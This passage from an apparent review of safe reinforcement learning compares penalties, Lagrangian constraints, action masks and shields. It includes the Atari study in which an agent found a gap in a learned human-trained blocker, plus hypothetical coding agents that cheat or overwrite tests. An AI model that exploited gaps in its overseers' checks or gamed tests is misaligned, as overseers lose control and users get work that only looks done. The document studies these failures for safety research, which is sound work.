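No fixed penalty would have solved the problem in that example. The agent always cheats when λ is below 0.65 and never cheats when it is above. At 0.65, cheating and honesty are equally rewarding, so every mixture of the two is optimal and the penalty doesn't steer the agent towards 1%. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

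*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in a simple monitoring task. From a base, an agent can go to either of two sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

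The agent cannot learn this from any fixed reward for visiting the sites. If time at the base is worth 1 and time at each site is worth less, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one site is worth more than 1 and more than the other site, the agent stays at that site permanently. If all three are worth 1, every policy earns the same reward.

A Lagrangian method deals with this by switching between policies as the multipliers rise and fall. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multipliers keep updating and the agent always follows the best policy for their current values, its behaviour over time meets the limits and earns close to the highest possible reward. But an engineer who stops training cannot expect the current policy to be nearly optimal. In practice, the policy also lags behind the multipliers. In one of Calvo-Fullana and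 colleagues' runs, a multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000.

Their remedy is to give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, train it for many possible values, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent operates. In a larger task, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 test runs. The method suits a patrolling robot, but someone must keep measuring the costs after training. It also meets limits by alternating between behaviours. A coding agent could meet a 1% limit on cheating by cheating constantly on one day in a hundred, and the limit would not protect anyone who used it that day.

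Developers usually deploy the last policy that training produces. But Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees apply to a mixture that picks at random from all the policies produced during training, any one of which might break the limit badly. Their method adds a term that grows with the square of the violation, and lowers the multiplier only slightly when the policy is well within its limit. They prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best return and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

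In the proof, the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. Each round involves its own training, and the total number of gradient calculations grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the allowed error multiplies this bound by 64. The full guarantee covers policies stored as tables and one simple parametric family. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues rely on experiments, in which their method performed about as well as established ones.

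### Controlling each update

Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only once training has converged. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) note in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that, in practice, these methods often exceed the limit during training because the current λ may be too low. Other algorithms are designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit.

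The best-known constrained method is *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO runs the current policy and estimates how much each action would raise or lower future reward and future cost. It then looks for the new policy with the largest predicted gain in reward, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost must stay within the limit, so if the current policy's cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the update may add at most 5. The new policy must also stay within a *trust region*, where its action probabilities differ only slightly from the current ones. This is because the predictions rely on states that the current policy visited, and a very different policy would visit other states.

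Solving this problem exactly is too hard when the policy is a neural network, so CPO approximates it. It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and the distance between policies as a quadratic one. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) argues that these approximations produce policies that only nearly satisfy the limit. If the current policy already exceeds the limit, there may be no permitted step that brings it back, and the algorithm needs a separate recovery procedure.

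Chow and colleagues start from a policy that meets the cost limit and compute a bound on future cost for every state, leaving some slack for improvement. They keep each update within these bounds by either correcting the policy's parameters or adding a network layer that adjusts its actions. If the estimates are accurate, every intermediate policy is safe enough to deploy. They tested the method in simulation and on Fetch, a real wheeled robot that had to navigate indoors.

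Zhang and colleagues use a penalty instead. Their algorithm, P3O, minimises

(reward loss) + κ · max(0, estimated cost − limit)

so the penalty is zero while the policy is within its limit. They prove that the penalised problem has exactly the same solutions as the constrained one once κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier at the optimum. This also avoids the difficulty with the 1% limit. If the coding agent cheats with probability x, its objective is 0.35 + 0.65x − κ·max(0, x − 0.01). For any κ above 0.65, the best x is exactly 0.01. An ordinary penalty charges for every unsafe action, whereas P3O charges only for the amount by which the policy's average cost exceeds the limit.

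In practice, P3O relies on estimates whose error can grow with κ, so κ should not be much larger than necessary. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a penalty has no effect until the policy has crossed the limit. They add a small bonus for staying within it. The bonus levels off as cost falls further, so that the agent does not become too cautious to finish its task.

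Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, with a Lagrangian version of PPO, and with FOCOPS, which, like CPO, solves a constrained problem at each update. In AntCircle, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region. In PointGather, a simpler robot collects apples and must avoid bombs. The table gives averages over five training runs.

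| Algorithm | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

CPO exceeded both limits. The Lagrangian method met both but missed much of the available reward in AntCircle, where its cost was only about half the limit.

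### An average limit is not a cap

All these algorithms limit expected cost, which is an average over many episodes. An agent with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25. Limiting the average may be enough for some hazards, such as wear on a machine. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast average limits with limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joint or the minimum distance between cars. Exceeding a torque limit once can damage the hardware permanently. Engineers often enforce these per-step limits with a safety filter, or treat any violation as a permanent failure with a heavy penalty.

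If costs cannot be negative, setting d to 0 turns the average limit into a ban, because the average can be zero only if the agent practically never incurs a cost. It also stops the cycling between policies. In the coding example, λ would rise past 0.65 and not fall again, which fits the theorem that a finite penalty suffices when no risk is acceptable. But training measures cost over a limited number of episodes, and an agent that cheats once in 10,000 episodes will show no cheating in 99% of batches of 100.

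Designers can also cap the cost of each episode. They then add the running total to the agent's state so that its actions can depend on how much cost it has already accumulated. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows how large a penalty must be to keep the probability of exceeding the cap below a chosen level. Suppose an agent could gain at most 10 in average reward by ignoring a cap of 25. If every episode over the cap incurs a penalty of 8 per unit of its total cost, each such episode loses at least 200. Exceeding the cap in more than 5% of episodes would then lose more than 10 on average, so the best policy exceeds it in at most 5% of episodes.

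Another design makes the penalty infinite once the allowance runs out, to rule out violations almost entirely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove limits on how much reward the agent loses and how far it breaks the constraint while it learns.

### How well do these methods keep to their limits?

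Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, tested constrained methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The average cost of constrained policy optimisation (CPO) exceeded the limit on six tasks, with a maximum of 61.1. CPO trained for as many steps as the other methods, and Liu and colleagues note that it may need more. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, exceeded the limit on four tasks. It averaged 195.3 on one of these, where a simulated cheetah had to run without breaking a speed limit.

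Individual episodes could also far exceed the cost limit when the average was within it. On a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal, CPO's average cost was 19.4, below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 41.4. Since costs cannot be negative, some episodes must have had costs far above 25.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the falling multiplier. Once the policy is within its limit, λ drops, reward dominates again and training pushes the policy back out. During training, their method searches near each action the policy proposes for one with a lower estimated cost, then pulls the policy towards it. This pull does not weaken when the policy becomes safe, though it applies only when the search finds a better action. The agent always carries out its own action, so this is not a shield. Added to SAC-Lag, the method kept average cost at or below 14.4 on every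 task. Its reward was lower than SAC-Lag's on the cheetah task, 2,658 against 3,322, but more than twice as high on a simulated ant task. With the limit cut to 5 on four of the tasks, its highest average cost was 1.8.

Industrial planning is harder. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine environments from problems such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and running chemical plants. They tested eight algorithms and used a conventional optimisation program to find the best possible reward. They counted a problem as solved if an algorithm came within 35% of that reward with a cost below 25. By this fairly lenient standard, five of the eight main case studies were solved by at least one algorithm. No algorithm solved the other three, which involved blending materials and scheduling chemical production.

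TRPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method with trust-region updates, met the cost limit most often, in five environments, compared with four for CPO and three for P3O. P3O's cost also differed substantially between training and evaluation in four of the case studies, so its good results on the robot tasks did not carry over reliably. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the unsolved problems are hard because a small change in an action can suddenly make a plan impossible, for instance by assigning two jobs to the same machine. Algorithms that improve a policy in small steps have little indication that such a change is near. Ramanujam and colleagues recommend research on enforcing hard limits when the agent selects its action, which is when a shield or mask operates.

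## Which works better during training, a block or a penalty?

In theory, a perfect safety filter and a large enough penalty both lead to the best safe policy. But the two methods can differ in how fast the agent learns and how much harm it does during training. Two experiments compare them directly. One tests an action mask against penalties in a strategy game. In the other, first a person and then a trained network blocked an agent's worst mistakes in Atari games.

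### What a mask does to the learning signal

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a small example. A policy chooses among four actions, numbered 0 to 3. Its network outputs a score for each action, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

π(i) = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ)

All four logits start at 1, so each action has probability 0.25. Every action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Suppose the policy picks action 0. The update changes each logit by the reward times the derivative of log π(0) with respect to that logit. This derivative is 1 − π(0) for action 0 and −π(i) for every other action i, so the logit for action 0 rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25 each.

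If the rules forbid action 2, the mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The other three actions now have probability 0.33 each, and the same calculation gives 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Action 2's logit receives no gradient because the mask has overwritten it with a constant, so changing the original logit would not affect the probabilities.

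A penalty does reach that logit. If an unmasked policy picks action 2 and receives −1, the update pushes the logit down by 0.75.

| What happens | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask; picks action 0, reward 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Action 2 masked; picks action 0, reward 1 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| No mask; picks action 2, reward −1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

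Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies.

The update is correct only while the policy is masked, though. After one masked update with a step size of 1, the logits are 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. Without the mask, the forbidden action would then have probability 0.23, compared with 0.16 for each of the two allowed actions that the policy didn't pick. In a real network, a masked action's logit can still drift because all the logits depend on shared weights, but no reward or penalty for the action itself ever lowers it.

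### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón then trained PPO agents on μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had up to 200 steps to harvest resources, and earned 1 point for each harvest and another for each delivery to its base. At each step it picked a unit by its location on the map and gave it an order. Usually only two squares held a unit it could usefully command. A random guess would hit one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map, but only about 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map.

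One group of agents had a partial mask, which let them choose only valid units and attack targets but still allowed them to give a unit an impossible order. Other groups had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with the mask and then tested them without it. The table gives average returns over four training runs.

| Map | With mask | Best result with any penalty | Mask removed after training | Invalid units chosen per game, mask removed |
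|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the larger maps, the penalised agents almost never chose an invalid unit, except with the largest penalty on the largest map, where they still did so about 50 times a game. But none of these penalised agents learned to harvest. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, while agents trained with a penalty of 1 never chose an invalid unit but scored no points.

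An oversized penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with a penalty of zero also failed on the larger maps. On the 24 × 24 map, they chose an invalid unit 198 times in a 200-step game. The main obstacle was finding a useful action among hundreds of useless ones, most of which the mask removed. Masked agents earned their first reward after less than 0.1% of training on every map, while unmasked agents on the three larger maps needed between 0.4% and 3.4%. This is strong evidence for masking when most actions are useless, but weaker evidence for masking a coding agent that has thousands of useful commands and a few dangerous ones.

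The actions in this game were also invalid rather than dangerous. Ordering an empty square to move only wastes a turn, so an agent without its mask could make 150 such mistakes and still score 17 points, far more than any penalised agent scored on the three larger maps. If each mistake had broken something, the ranking would have reversed, because most of the penalised agents made almost none.

Huang and Ontañón tried one more variant, in which the mask restricted the agent's choices but the update used the unmasked probabilities. In the four-action example, this update would lower the forbidden action's logit by 0.25 whenever the policy picked another action and earned a reward. These agents scored about as well as the properly masked ones, or better. But their policy changed abruptly between updates, which PPO is designed to prevent, and on the largest map they took 49% of training to solve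 the task, compared with 18% for the properly masked agents. Huang and Ontañón did not report how these agents behaved without their mask.

### Unlearning an action before it is needed

Unmasked training can also suppress useful actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so each update there makes the agent less likely to choose it. The network uses the same weights in the corridor and at the staircase, so by the time the agent reaches the stairs, it hardly ever tries to descend.

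They analyse a policy whose logit for action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a. Here φ(s) is a list of numbers with which the network describes the state, and w_a is a list of weights for that action. Each update in the corridor changes w_a so as to lower the logit there. If the descriptions of the corridor and the staircase overlap, the logit at the staircase falls as well. Suppose there are n actions, all equally likely at first, and K is the total fall in the logit before the agent first reaches the staircase. Then

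π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

so the probability shrinks exponentially as K grows.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The agent can descend only on a ladder, and only after it has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability that the agent would descend when it could fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

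In Craftax, invalid actions do nothing and carry no penalty. An action becomes less likely whenever it does worse than the alternatives, and a penalty would widen that gap. Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping choices random, which keeps the action's probability above zero. But the minimum that the theorem guarantees is only e^(−10,000) for a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus coefficient of 0.01.

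The unmasked agents recovered once they had found enough ladders by chance. After a billion steps, the best of them scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents with the same network. The mask mostly sped up learning in this game, whereas in μRTS the agents learned only with the mask.

A penalty raises a safety concern when the action it discourages is unsafe in some states and necessary in others. A coding agent that loses reward for editing test files while fixing bugs might become reluctant to edit them when a user asks for new tests. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test such a case, but the mechanism they describe would apply.

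Without the true mask, their masked agents' scores fell from 45.6 to −0.9, and the agents did much worse than Huang and Ontañón's did without theirs. Early in training, masked agents gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 even in states where it was impossible. The mask in Craftax also stopped agents from walking into lava, so some of the actions it removed were dangerous.

Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy was to train the network to predict which actions were valid while it learned the game, giving most weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour most. Agents trained this way scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 when the network's own predictions replaced it. They still needed a mask, but the network could now supply it. The method requires correct labels for valid actions during training.

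*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) argues against using penalties to teach an agent which actions are allowed. Whether an action is valid is fixed, so the agent has no reason to repeat a known violation. A penalty mixes this fixed information with rewards that vary by chance, which makes validity harder to learn.

One model covers problems where nobody can compute the mask beforehand, such as designing a building when checking each design takes a long simulation. A score with d unknown coefficients determines whether an action is valid, and each attempt reveals the exact score. A learner that avoids every action that earlier scores show to be invalid makes at most d mistakes. That is acceptable when a mistake wastes a simulation, but mistakes that hurt someone have to be prevented from the start.

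### A human blocker in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed. They set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some safe actions.

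Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined some.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Moving up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Another choice by the agent |

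The agent could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. The method would be harder to apply to the car heading for a cliff, because the overseer must act long before anything looks wrong.

A second set of agents also began under human oversight but afterwards received only penalties, with no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so no reward could make up for causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty.

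Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. Penalties greatly reduced the total, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any game. With blocking, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. They also seemed to improve faster than the penalised agents and reached much better scores, although the Blocker often overrode their actions. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

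However, the blocked agents were also penalised for each blocked attempt. The experiment therefore shows what blocking adds to a penalty, but not how blocking would perform without one. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising interventions made them rarer, so agents that were blocked but not penalised might have attempted more catastrophic actions.

### Why the penalised agents relapsed

To find out why penalties never fully worked, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe late in training. They varied whether the policy sampled actions from its probabilities or always took the most probable one, and whether it kept learning.

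| How the policy chose | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from its probabilities | on | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | on | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Sampled from its probabilities | off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | off | 0 (0) |

With learning on, the agent attempted the forbidden action about once every 13 episodes when it always took the most probable action, compared with once every 83 when it sampled from its policy. Random sampling therefore can't account for all the attempts, because always taking the most probable action would then have ended them. Turning learning off reduced the attempts in both cases, so something in the continued training was making the agent more likely to choose the forbidden action again. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic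 action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

Saunders and colleagues blame *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because its newer training data no longer include it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why this affects safety in particular. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the recent data, so nothing corrects the network's estimate for the catastrophe when later updates change the shared weights to suit other situations. The estimate drifts until the agent tries the catastrophic action again, is penalized and relearns to avoid it.

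A bigger penalty does not solve this problem, because the penalized examples are no longer in the training data. A policy stored as a table does not have the problem, since changing one entry does not affect the others. The theorem that a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe is therefore of limited use here, because a network that keeps training may not stay near an optimal policy.

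A blocked agent can also forget to avoid a catastrophic action, but when it tries the action again, the block prevents the harm and the agent receives another penalty. An agent trained only with penalties has to cause another catastrophe before it is penalised again.

Lipton and colleagues use a penalty instead of a shield to keep the learner from forgetting which states are dangerous. They train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability F(s′) that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps of state s′. They store dangerous and safe states separately and draw half of the fear model's training examples from each store, so its training always includes dangerous states. The learner then subtracts λF(s′) from its Q-learning target, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

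On simple test problems, these agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and had fewer catastrophes than ordinary Q-learners. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, with an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward falls by at most λε, where ε is how often the best policy enters dangerous states. These results suggest that penalties can work for longer if training keeps old examples of catastrophes, though the agent still has to experience some catastrophes to create those examples.

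Forgetting can affect constrained methods too. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), an agent trained with CPO moved from a task with a faucet to one with a button. Its safety violations jumped, although the definition of safety had not changed, and they jumped again when it returned to the button task. A method built for changing tasks avoided this, apparently by giving up some performance.

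### When the agent finds a gap in the block

Road Runner, in which the player controls a bird chased by a coyote, was harder for the Blocker because the agent had an incentive to die. By dying at the right moment on the first level, it could replay part of that level and earn more than it would on the second, which takes a long time to master. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time.

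After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not prevent the deaths. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. With the new version, the agent died on average about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 500 with the old version and once every 200 with no oversight.

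A block with a gap can therefore seem to work for a long time before it fails. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for such gaps whenever exploiting them would increase the reward. An informed shield has the same problem, because an action it fails to recognise earns no penalty either. Shields computed from a correct model and rule do not have this weakness, but nobody had such a model for the game's images.

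Human oversight was also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the agent trying to enter the forbidden zone took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt per 166 observations. Attempts were this frequent only because the agent was untrained. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it made about one attempt per 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

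Even an untrained agent can be too cautious to supply the examples. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to hide to the left of the first barrier, where it would not be penalised, and so rarely threatened the other two. Waiting for it to do so would have taken about 70 hours of labelling, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. They suggest other ways to save human time, such as using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, or calling the human back only when the agent nears an unfamiliar area.

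### When blocking speeds up learning and when it slows it down

Newer experiments compare the methods on actions that are actually unsafe within the simulation. In a grid world built by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and it received a penalty of 1 for each capture. Unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent and kept getting caught throughout training. Agents with a shield that assumed the worst about the opponent's moves quickly learned to reach the goal.

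*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties of 0.1 to 1 in a simulated city. The agent had to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians, and on a larger map it also had to stay out of a military zone. It chose whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next crossing. The paper's shield learns to estimate the probability that a manoeuvre will be safe from start to finish. It then scales down the probability of choosing risky manoeuvres, which strongly discourages dangerous ones but does not rule all of them out.

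On the small map, agents trained with a penalty reached the destination at every penalty size but committed 94 to 112 violations during training. Compared with the penalty, a shield that learned alongside the agent reduced violations by 79%, and a shield trained in advance reduced them by 99%. On the large map, where the safe route was a long detour, no agent trained with a penalty reached the destination. An agent trained with a Lagrangian method did, with 773 violations in the version Ascari and colleagues selected. Raising the method's multiplier faster reduced violations to about 200, but the agent could no longer solve the task. Their shield solved it with 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, even without advance training.

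Shielded agents can still fail, however. On the same map, agents with a simpler shield that checked only one step ahead never learned to reach the destination. Unshielded agents that chose single steps also failed, so the length of the route was probably a bigger obstacle than the shield.

A shield can also slow learning. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shielded agents stayed safe throughout training but learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most environments. They were much slower in two environments, where the quickest route was dangerous. Unshielded agents found that route immediately, while shielded agents had to discover a bridge or a way around the lava. CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO learned to respect the same safety constraint, but neither earned the best possible reward in every environment.

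Whether a block speeds up learning depends on what it removes. In μRTS it removed useless choices, but in the lava worlds it removed the easiest way to earn reward. An effective penalty would have to steer agents away from that route too.

The evidence on harm during training is more consistent. Agents that learn from penalties alone have to cause harm before they can learn to avoid it, and they can cause it again if they forget what they learned. A good block avoids both problems, although Road Runner shows how much this depends on the block's quality.

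The evidence does not show whether a block or a penalty leaves a safer policy after training. In μRTS, agents trained only with a mask chose invalid units up to 165 times a game after the mask was removed. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues used both a block and a penalty, and their agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. The penalty might explain much of that difference, but the games, rules and learning algorithms also differed. Saunders and colleagues did not train an agent with blocking alone, so their results cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the block.

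## Do policies trained under a shield come to depend on it?

Removing a shield makes almost any policy less safe, so a rise in accidents afterwards does not show that the policy had come to depend on it. A fair test compares the policy with one that learned the same task without a shield, running both unshielded. The mask-removal results from μRTS do not meet this standard, because on the larger maps no agent trained without a mask learned to play well enough to serve as a comparison.

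In the game Snake, once the shield was removed, the learners trained with it did worse than the one trained without it. A simulated drone trained with a safety filter could barely follow its course without the filter unless training had also heavily penalised unsafe proposed actions. Dependence can have several causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

### A masked action gets no feedback

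Suppose a coding agent can edit the program, rerun the tests or overwrite the tests at each step. All three logits start at 0, and a mask blocks overwriting. Editing helps and rerunning unchanged tests does not, so training raises the logit for editing to 2 and lowers the logit for rerunning to −2. The logit for overwriting gets no gradient and stays at 0. A second agent trains without a mask but loses reward whenever it overwrites the tests. Its logits end at 4 for editing, 0 for rerunning and −4 for overwriting.

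| Agent | Edit | Rerun | Overwrite | Chance of overwriting within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked training, mask on | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked training, mask off | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 99.8% |
| Penalised training, no mask | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.6% |

The two agents behave almost identically while the mask is on. If the mask is removed, the agent trained with it is almost certain to overwrite the tests during a 50-step task.

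Longer training under the mask would help a little, because the probability of overwriting, the masked action, falls as the logit for editing rises. But that logit would have to reach about 8 to bring overwriting down to 0.0003, and progress slows long before that. The average update is proportional to the product of the two allowed actions' probabilities, which is about 0.018 when their logits are 2 and −2 and about 50 times smaller when they are 4 and −4. The agent already edits 98% of the time, so it has little left to learn from its reward. In a state where both allowed actions are equally good, their logits might never move, and overwriting would keep a probability of one third.

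A Q-learning agent learns nothing about a masked action, so its estimate for that action stays at the starting value. With a starting value of 0, the agent will choose the forbidden action as soon as the mask is gone if the allowed actions are worth −3 and −5, but not if they are worth 5 and 3. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an unsafe action can look like a safe alternative to an agent that has never received a negative reward for it.

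Real networks share weights across states, which makes them less predictable than this example. A masked action's logit may fall if the network has learned in other states that the action is bad, or rise if the action is useful in states where the mask allows it. A coding agent that often has good reason to write files could be more inclined to overwrite the tests than the example suggests.

### A post-shield can reward the unsafe proposal

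With a post-shield, the policy proposes the unsafe action, so training has to account for that action. Suppose a car's policy proposes steering 24°, the shield changes this to 10°, and the car earns a reward of 5. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record this step. The table assumes a penalty of 2 when the shield corrects an action.

| Method | Recorded for 24° | Recorded for 10° |
|---|---|---|
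| Naive | 5 | nothing |
| Adaption penalty | 3 | nothing |
| Safe action | nothing | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

The naive method gives 24° the same credit as 10°, so the policy does not learn to prefer the safe angle. The safe-action method avoids this false credit but, like a mask, provides no direct evidence against 24°. Only the two methods with a penalty provide a training signal that the proposed action was worse than its replacement.

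Alshiekh and colleagues offer two update rules. One penalizes the proposed action when the shield corrects it and credits the executed action with its reward, so it resembles the last method in the table. Designers may have a reason to omit the penalty. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions while another agent circled between them. The only version that found the best route ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for corrections. The versions with penalties learned a worse route.

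How strongly naive training encourages unsafe proposals depends on what the shield replaces them with. If the two safe actions give rewards of 5 and 1 and the shield picks between them at random, an unsafe proposal earns 3 on average, so the policy does better by choosing the higher-reward action itself. If the shield always substitutes the best safe action, the policy loses no reward by leaving the choice to the shield. This may partly explain why, in the quadrotor experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, agents with random replacement needed far fewer interventions than agents with projection.

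Projection also hides how unsafe a proposed action was. If 24° and 30° both become 10°, they lead to the same result, and the learner can't tell which was further from safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares treating projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy as a final layer and calculating gradients through it. Aliasing does more damage in the built-in version. Beyond the limit, a small change in the proposed angle doesn't change the executed one, so the gradient there is zero and can't move the proposal back toward the limit. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows that leaving the projection out of the gradient generally makes the gradient biased.

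A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the missing information, because 30° then incurs a larger penalty than 24°. Krasowski and colleagues got good results with a constant penalty but warn that penalties could fail in other environments, for instance through reward hacking.

### The policy never sees what lies beyond the shield

A good shield also keeps the agent out of dangerous states, so the agent gets no practice at escaping from them. In the five-cell row from the shield-synthesis example, the absolute shield never lets the drone into cell 4, from which it should fly west at once. A drone trained without a shield has entered cell 4 many times and crashed often enough to learn this. The shielded drone's network still outputs an action for cell 4, but that action isn't based on any experience there. Once the shield is removed, a single bad move in cell 3 can take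 the drone into cell 4, where it has never flown.

Penalising blocked proposals can teach the drone not to hover in cell 3, but not what to do in cell 4. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that unshielded agents may sometimes learn the environment's dynamics better because they have explored unsafe actions.

### Snake with and without a shield

Könighofer and colleagues tested shield dependence in a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all the apples of its colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The learner controlled one snake, and a previously trained agent controlled the other.

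While the snake travelled towards a crossing, the probabilistic shield computed the collision risk of each exit. Computing these risks up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, even in the worst case.

A simple learner that tracked only the distance to the next apple won 96 of 100 games after training with a shield and 54 after training without one. The shield stayed on during this evaluation, so the result shows that shielding helped but does not test whether the policy depends on the shield.

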